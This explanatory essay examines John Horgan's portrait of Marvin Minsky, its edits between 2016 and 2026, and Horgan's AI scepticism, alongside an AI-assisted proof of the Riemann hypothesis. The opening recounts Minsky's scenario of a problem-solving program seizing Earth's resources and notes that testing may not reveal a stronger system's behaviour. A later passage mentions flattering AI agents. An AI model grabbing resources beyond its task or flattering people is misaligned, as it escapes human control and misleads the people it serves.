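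Minsky's best-known warning is about a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit him with suggesting that such a program might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The program's goal is harmless, but it has no instructions for when to stop, and more computing power helps with almost any hard problem.

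Yet by the end of his life Minsky found such scenarios "hard to take seriously", the Washington Post reported when he died in 2016. He was confident that people would test AI thoroughly before using it. This is a weak answer to his own example, because a test can only show how a machine behaves while it is weak or confined enough to test. The danger he had described comes from a machine that can act on a much larger scale.

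### Machine science in mathematics

People now have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, largely from a machine. The machine did not take over the Earth's resources, but that is little evidence of what a far more powerful system would do. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It limits the error in a standard formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number. Below one trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

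On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read, and said he couldn't produce one. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and said it was about 60,000.

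The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks covered whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles and proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but do not explain why.

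So Minsky was right that machines would carry on where people had got stuck, in this case for 167 years. But a person also took part. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Horgan's worry about whether people would take part therefore does not apply here, but his worry about understanding does, because mathematicians still have no proof they can read.

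Many leading mathematicians share the first worry. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026), who also signed it, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying until students could learn them. If AI companies produce solutions faster than anyone can simplify the ideas behind them, more problems will be solved, but understanding may not increase.

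In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gave a reply that Minsky would probably have liked. Nguyen agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but called understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. This is a good argument for using machine proofs, but a weak one against the medallists, who were talking about what research is for. People can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, pointed out that universities and journals had themselves spent decades rewarding output, which was more awkward for the medallists.

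The gap in understanding may also be temporary. Human experts have already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the new proof, Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the new proof's ideas will take years. AI may speed this up, but explanations are harder to check than proofs, because no program can yet certify that a person has understood an argument the way Lean can certify that the argument is correct.

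## How did Horgan portray Minsky, and how did his view change?

Horgan spends more than a third of his account on Minsky's character before he gets to the theory of mind. Readers see Minsky fence with pliers and comfort a nervous student before he calls Horgan a racist. The character sketch prepares readers for both the theory and Horgan's final verdict on Minsky.

### Many Minskys

The account opens with the warnings about AI's falling fortunes and Minsky's outrageous remarks. Horgan prints the advice to use only what Minsky says three times, then prints remarks that Minsky apparently made once. Including the advice is fair to Minsky in one way, since it tells readers that he may not mean everything he says. It is also convenient for Horgan, who can use the shocking quotations without deciding which are serious.

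In Horgan's profile, Minsky fidgets, blinks and pushes things around his desk. He carries his pliers in a holster, and Horgan compares him to Buddha "reincarnated as a hyperactive hacker". At first he comes across as a curmudgeon who scorns other theorists and his own laboratory. He cheers up after he and Horgan arrive a day late for a lecture on a chess-playing computer and join some researchers in a lounge. He tells stories about chess programs and about his late friend, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who refused to look at MIT's robots in case their "boring realism" weighed down his imagination. One researcher notices that he and Minsky carry the same kind of pliers and draws his, and they jab at each other. On the way back, Minsky meets a heavily pregnant doctoral candidate who has an examination the next day. He tells her she shouldn't be nervous and gently presses his forehead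 against hers.

Watching this, Horgan realizes "that there are many Minskys" and moves straight on to *The Society of Mind* and its claim that the brain contains many specialized structures. The transition gives readers new to Minsky's agents something to picture, but the scenes are very weak evidence for the theory. Most people are ruder about their rivals than to a frightened student, so Minsky would behave the same way even if he were wrong about the mind. His agents are also far simpler than moods, since one that grasps a block cannot be charming or rude.

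Horgan also had the impression that Minsky was making up his ideas on the spot rather than recalling them. That can be only partly true, since Minsky had published most of them years before, though his phrasing was probably new.

### A romantic for the end of science

Horgan concludes that Minsky, supposedly a "rabid reductionist", was an anti-reductionist and a "scientific romantic" who cared more about the quest for knowledge than about the knowledge itself. As evidence, he cites Minsky's revulsion at single-mindedness, his fondness for Freud and his passion for learning. Minsky had told him, "It's so thrilling not to be able to do something."

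Minsky does sound like a romantic, but that doesn't make him an anti-reductionist. Horgan's evidence is mostly about temperament, whereas reductionism is a view about explanation. Someone can love the quest and still believe that the parts of a mind fully explain it. Minsky believed roughly that, since his theory builds intelligence out of agents that have none. He rejected only the hope of finding a few simple laws. A mechanic can likewise say that it would take a thousand pages to describe a car and still believe that its parts explain how it runs.

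Minsky had once hoped for something simpler himself. Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, was his friend for more than thirty years. Wolfram's *Farewell, Marvin Minsky (1927–2016)* (2016) describes a 1956 paper in which Minsky discussed building complicated machinery from a few basic elements. By 1961 Minsky had worked through all 4,096 of the simplest Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape, but none did anything very complicated. Wolfram thinks that Minsky was ultimately disappointed with what mathematics could achieve, and if so, his warnings about physics envy came partly from experience.

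A romantic like Minsky was useful to Horgan's argument in *The End of Science*, which Horgan (1997) summarized for the website Edge in *Why I Think Science Is Ending*. Scientists have mapped physical reality from quarks to galaxies and worked out the main story from the big bang to *Homo sapiens*. Horgan believes that this picture is essentially true, so later scientists can fill in details but will make few, if any, discoveries as profound as evolution or quantum mechanics. Those too ambitious to settle for details turn to untestable speculation, which he calls ironic science. Like literature or philosophy, it offers interesting opinions but "does not converge on the truth".

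His chief example is superstring theory, which holds that everything consists of tiny strings. Directly probing anything that small would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around. Horgan told the podcast publisher Flux (2026) that he invented the term "ironic science" while writing about string theory. He said he prefers it to "pseudoscience", which he finds "kind of a mean term".

Horgan also told Flux that the book enraged scientists because he used "their own words and ideas against them". Minsky said several things that Horgan could use this way. He said that people may be near their limits as scientists and that no small set of axioms would explain the mind. He also praised Freud, whose psychoanalysis Horgan lists as ironic science. Minsky loved the quest more than the knowledge, so he had a lot to lose if the great discoveries were over.

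But Minsky disagreed with the thesis. He told Horgan that there was plenty left to do, and that scientists could find a final theory of the mind and check it. Horgan reports both statements fairly, but he leaves them out of his verdict.

The society of mind has some marks of ironic science. Wolfram once asked Minsky whether his later book on emotions offered a kind of knowledge a bit like Freud's, and Minsky said yes. The general theory is also very hard to refute. But Minsky proposed tests for a theory of mind, and he predicted that simple methods such as neural networks would make little progress. That prediction proved wrong, which could not happen in a purely ironic science. In 1997 Horgan called the mind "by far the most wide open frontier for science", so Minsky was working on the subject where Horgan's thesis was weakest.

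### Minsky as his friends knew him

People who knew Minsky well confirm much of the portrait. Minsky said he had been a hyperactive child who hated being told to relax. When Wolfram met him in about 1979, on a visit to the physicist Richard Feynman, Minsky brought up one unexpected topic after another. On a drive through Pasadena, he seemed unconcerned about the driving because he was busy listing what an AI would have to work out to drive.

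Wolfram writes that there sometimes seemed to be "two Marvins", one who proved theorems and one who talked about big, quirky ideas. As an example of the second, he recalls asking Minsky about spots on the plants in a flat he was subletting from Minsky's daughter. Minsky talked at length about how one might develop microrobots to chase mealybugs away. When Wolfram asked again what he should actually do, Minsky said to talk to his wife.

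The warnings that Minsky might be defensive were right about at least one subject. Patrick Winston, a former student who took over the laboratory from him, wrote in an obituary that Minsky "had no patience" with people who doubted that computers could match human intelligence. But he could be gracious when someone outdid him. In 1962 he designed the simplest universal Turing machine then known, which could carry out any computation given the right input. His record stood for about 40 years, until Wolfram published a simpler machine. Wolfram felt a little guilty, but Minsky was "very nice about it" and later helped judge a prize for settling whether an even simpler machine was universal.

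Horgan's account leaves out Minsky's teaching, apart from the moment with the doctoral candidate. Danny Hillis, who later designed a famous supercomputer, was an MIT freshman when he found Minsky building a computer in a basement. Hillis pointed out an error in one of the drawings. "Well, fix it," Minsky said, and then gave him something else to fix. Hillis supposed that after a while Minsky just assumed he worked there. Winston had a similar experience with his thesis proposal, which mentioned learning only in a footnote. Minsky leafed through it and told a colleague that the footnote looked interesting, and learning became the subject of the thesis.

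These memories come from grateful friends and are kinder than a journalist's would be. Still, they describe specific events, and they suggest that Minsky had an influence Horgan's readers would hardly guess at. Winston (2016), in *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*, wrote that without Minsky's determined advocacy in the early days, the field of AI "might have foundered".

### What Horgan changed between 2016 and 2026

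The two online versions show how Horgan edited the account over ten years. He posted the second on January 24, 2026, the tenth anniversary of Minsky's death, though he says he did so because of the uproar over AI.

The title changed most, from "The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)" to "Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me 'Racist'", which shifts attention from the theory to the quarrel. Horgan's account of the quarrel is no longer than before, and he adds no explanation of the insult. The new title mostly reflects how topical an argument about machine science had become.

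In the 2016 introduction, Horgan says he spent "an afternoon" with Minsky, but in the 2026 introduction he says "a day". The scenes he describes would fit into either, and either way he is judging Minsky's character from one visit.

Horgan also replaced one theorist with another. In his 2016 account, Minsky derides the biologist Gerald Edelman, who thought that consciousness depends on signals passing back and forth between areas of the brain, for rehashing old ideas about feedback. The 2026 account omits Edelman, and Minsky instead scorns "Roger Penrose and others" for doubting that computers can be conscious. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do, so he suits readers who are thinking about AI, but Horgan doesn't quote anything Minsky said about him.

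In 2026, Horgan removed the word "Korean" from his 2016 description of the doctoral candidate, whose nationality had no bearing on the story. He kept the description of Minsky's "vaguely Asian features," which accompanies the comparison to Buddha.

Some smaller edits matter more to the argument. In the 2016 version, Minsky cannot inhabit any "emotion" for long. Horgan changed the word to "persona" in 2026, which leads more neatly to the idea of many Minskys. In the earlier version, Minsky also ends his brain scanner example by saying that if nothing goes wrong, "that's the end of it". Horgan later cut those words, so Minsky sounds less as if he expects the science of mind to be completed. This suits the new ending, in which minds are definitely unknowable.

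Horgan even edited Minsky's quotes, cutting "I think" from "I think the important thing for us is to grow." This small change makes him sound slightly more dogmatic, and it is a good reason not to treat the later versions as a record of Minsky's exact words.

Both versions give much the same picture of Minsky, with the same verdict, the same order of scenes and most of the same quotations. In the later version, Horgan moved the visit into the present tense and added a postscript with a video of Minsky charming the audience at a 2012 workshop on music.

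### Minsky in *My Quantum Experiment*

Horgan's 2023 book describes a quantum mechanics course he took at Stevens, and its chapter *The Investment Principle* applies Minsky's idea in new ways. A fellow student complained that science teachers rush through a checklist of topics because their departments, their schools and even future employers press them to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had complained that quantum courses laboriously retrace obsolete ideas, and compared them to the QWERTY keyboard, which survives although better layouts exist. This reminded Horgan of Minsky. He then used the principle to explain why string theory has lasted so long, arguing that physicists who have spent years mastering its mathematics hate to admit that it is a dead end.

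These problems differ somewhat from Minsky's. His pianist plays the organ like a piano because at first that works better. Horgan's fellow student already wanted to teach differently, but a teacher cannot easily change the syllabus alone. That is closer to Minsky's example of the genetic code, which cannot change because too much depends on it. Horgan describes the string theorists as protecting time they have already spent, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. He may be right, but critics could have made the same charge against neural network researchers before 2010.

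Horgan also wondered how the principle applies to love, and wished he had asked Minsky. It would have been a good question, because Minsky compared strong liking to brain cancer but was married for 64 years.

The chapter is more critical of Minsky than the profile is. *The Investment Principle* reports that Minsky organized two conferences on a Caribbean island owned by Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sexual predator. The second was in 2011, after Epstein's conviction for "procuring a child for prostitution". Horgan writes that the association taints Minsky's legacy, and admits that he would probably have gone if invited. He does not mention the conferences in the 2026 repost.

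### From trust to doubt to dislike

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (Scientific American, December 2020), Horgan recalled that when he started writing about science, he believed researchers would surely build a flexible, all-purpose AI like HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. "And who was I to doubt authorities like Marvin Minsky?" he asked. He gradually became a doubter as he realized that minds remained as mysterious as ever.

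Horgan may have lost much of his trust before he met Minsky, which would reconcile the account of him as trusting with his writing about AI's "falling fortunes." He had started in the early 1980s, edited Frederick Hayes-Roth's forecast that AI would replace professionals, and then seen the boom collapse. In 1998 he tracked Hayes-Roth down to ask how his predictions had held up. Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." Some of the scepticism in the profile may also be hindsight, since the surviving versions descend from the 1996 book.

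Horgan's doubts were public long before 2020. The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) quotes him calling the singularity, the supposed moment when AI surpasses or merges with human intelligence, "a religious rather than a scientific vision". IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* summarizes his argument that each person's psyche appears to be "fundamentally irreducible", which would make it extremely hard to copy into a computer. He had drawn almost the same conclusion from Minsky's remarks about Yo-Yo Ma. In *Singularity Schtick*, a 2010 Scientific American column, he called believers in the singularity a "cult" and pointed out that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity.

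Horgan's doubts about smarter machines changed over the years, however. In 1993 he objected that their science would not be human science, but he did not tell Minsky that such machines were impossible. He even ended *The End of Science* by imagining what they would think about. In the 2020 column he wrote that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", adding, "That's my guess, and my hope."

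His main reason was that nobody understands the mind. But engineers can build something without understanding how it works, just as farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. He also argued that existing programs were too narrow. Hayes-Roth had told him that a chess program cannot easily be adapted to other tasks, and Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that success in narrow applications brings general intelligence no closer.

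That was a reasonable position in 2020, but it has not held up. By late 2026 a single language model can write software, hold a conversation and do advanced mathematics, as Claude did in Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Machines now equal or surpass nearly everyone at much difficult intellectual work. Horgan could still make much smaller claims than his original one, such as that people do some things better or that machines have no inner life. The latter may be part of what he meant when he wrote that they will always remain "mere machines".

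Horgan did not change his mind when chatbots arrived. In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, Horgan (2023) turned to Larson again for a sober view, and invited him to speak at Stevens. The reading list under the January 2026 repost includes pieces called "The Singularity Cult" and "Will AI Save Us From AI?"

Horgan's more recent complaints are about what AI does to people. "I hate AI," he told Flux in May 2026. He called it catastrophic for "the whole enterprise of human inquiry" and expected it to make people dumber. He also admitted that his attitude might be irrational, and that he was poorly equipped to argue about AI because he was trying to avoid it. Avoiding it became harder in September, when an AI agent named Wren emailed him. He begins his account, *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (Horgan, 2026), by saying that AI "freaks me out".

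This complaint doesn't depend on AI failing, and it is close to the one he made to Minsky in 1993. Ball (2026) shares some of his unease. In *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, he sees a "hair-raising fever dream of techno-utopianism" behind the development of AI where there should be serious reflection. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer are closer to Minsky. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether scientists have anything left to do, and answer "More than ever".

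Horgan still believes that knowledge has limits, and was teaching this to first-year students in the autumn of 2026. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) argues that even a godlike computer would go mad trying to work out why anything exists. He got the idea from a drug trip in 1981 and concedes that he could be wrong.

In the 2023 book he used Minsky to support a similar view. *The Investment Principle* has Minsky saying that superintelligent machines will be as puzzled as people are by free will and how mind relates to body. Minsky did argue this in the 1965 paper "Matter, Mind, and Models", but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He thought a mind finds itself puzzling because it has only a simplified model of itself. A machine's puzzlement, like a person's, would therefore reveal something about that model, not show that the mystery is beyond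 explanation.
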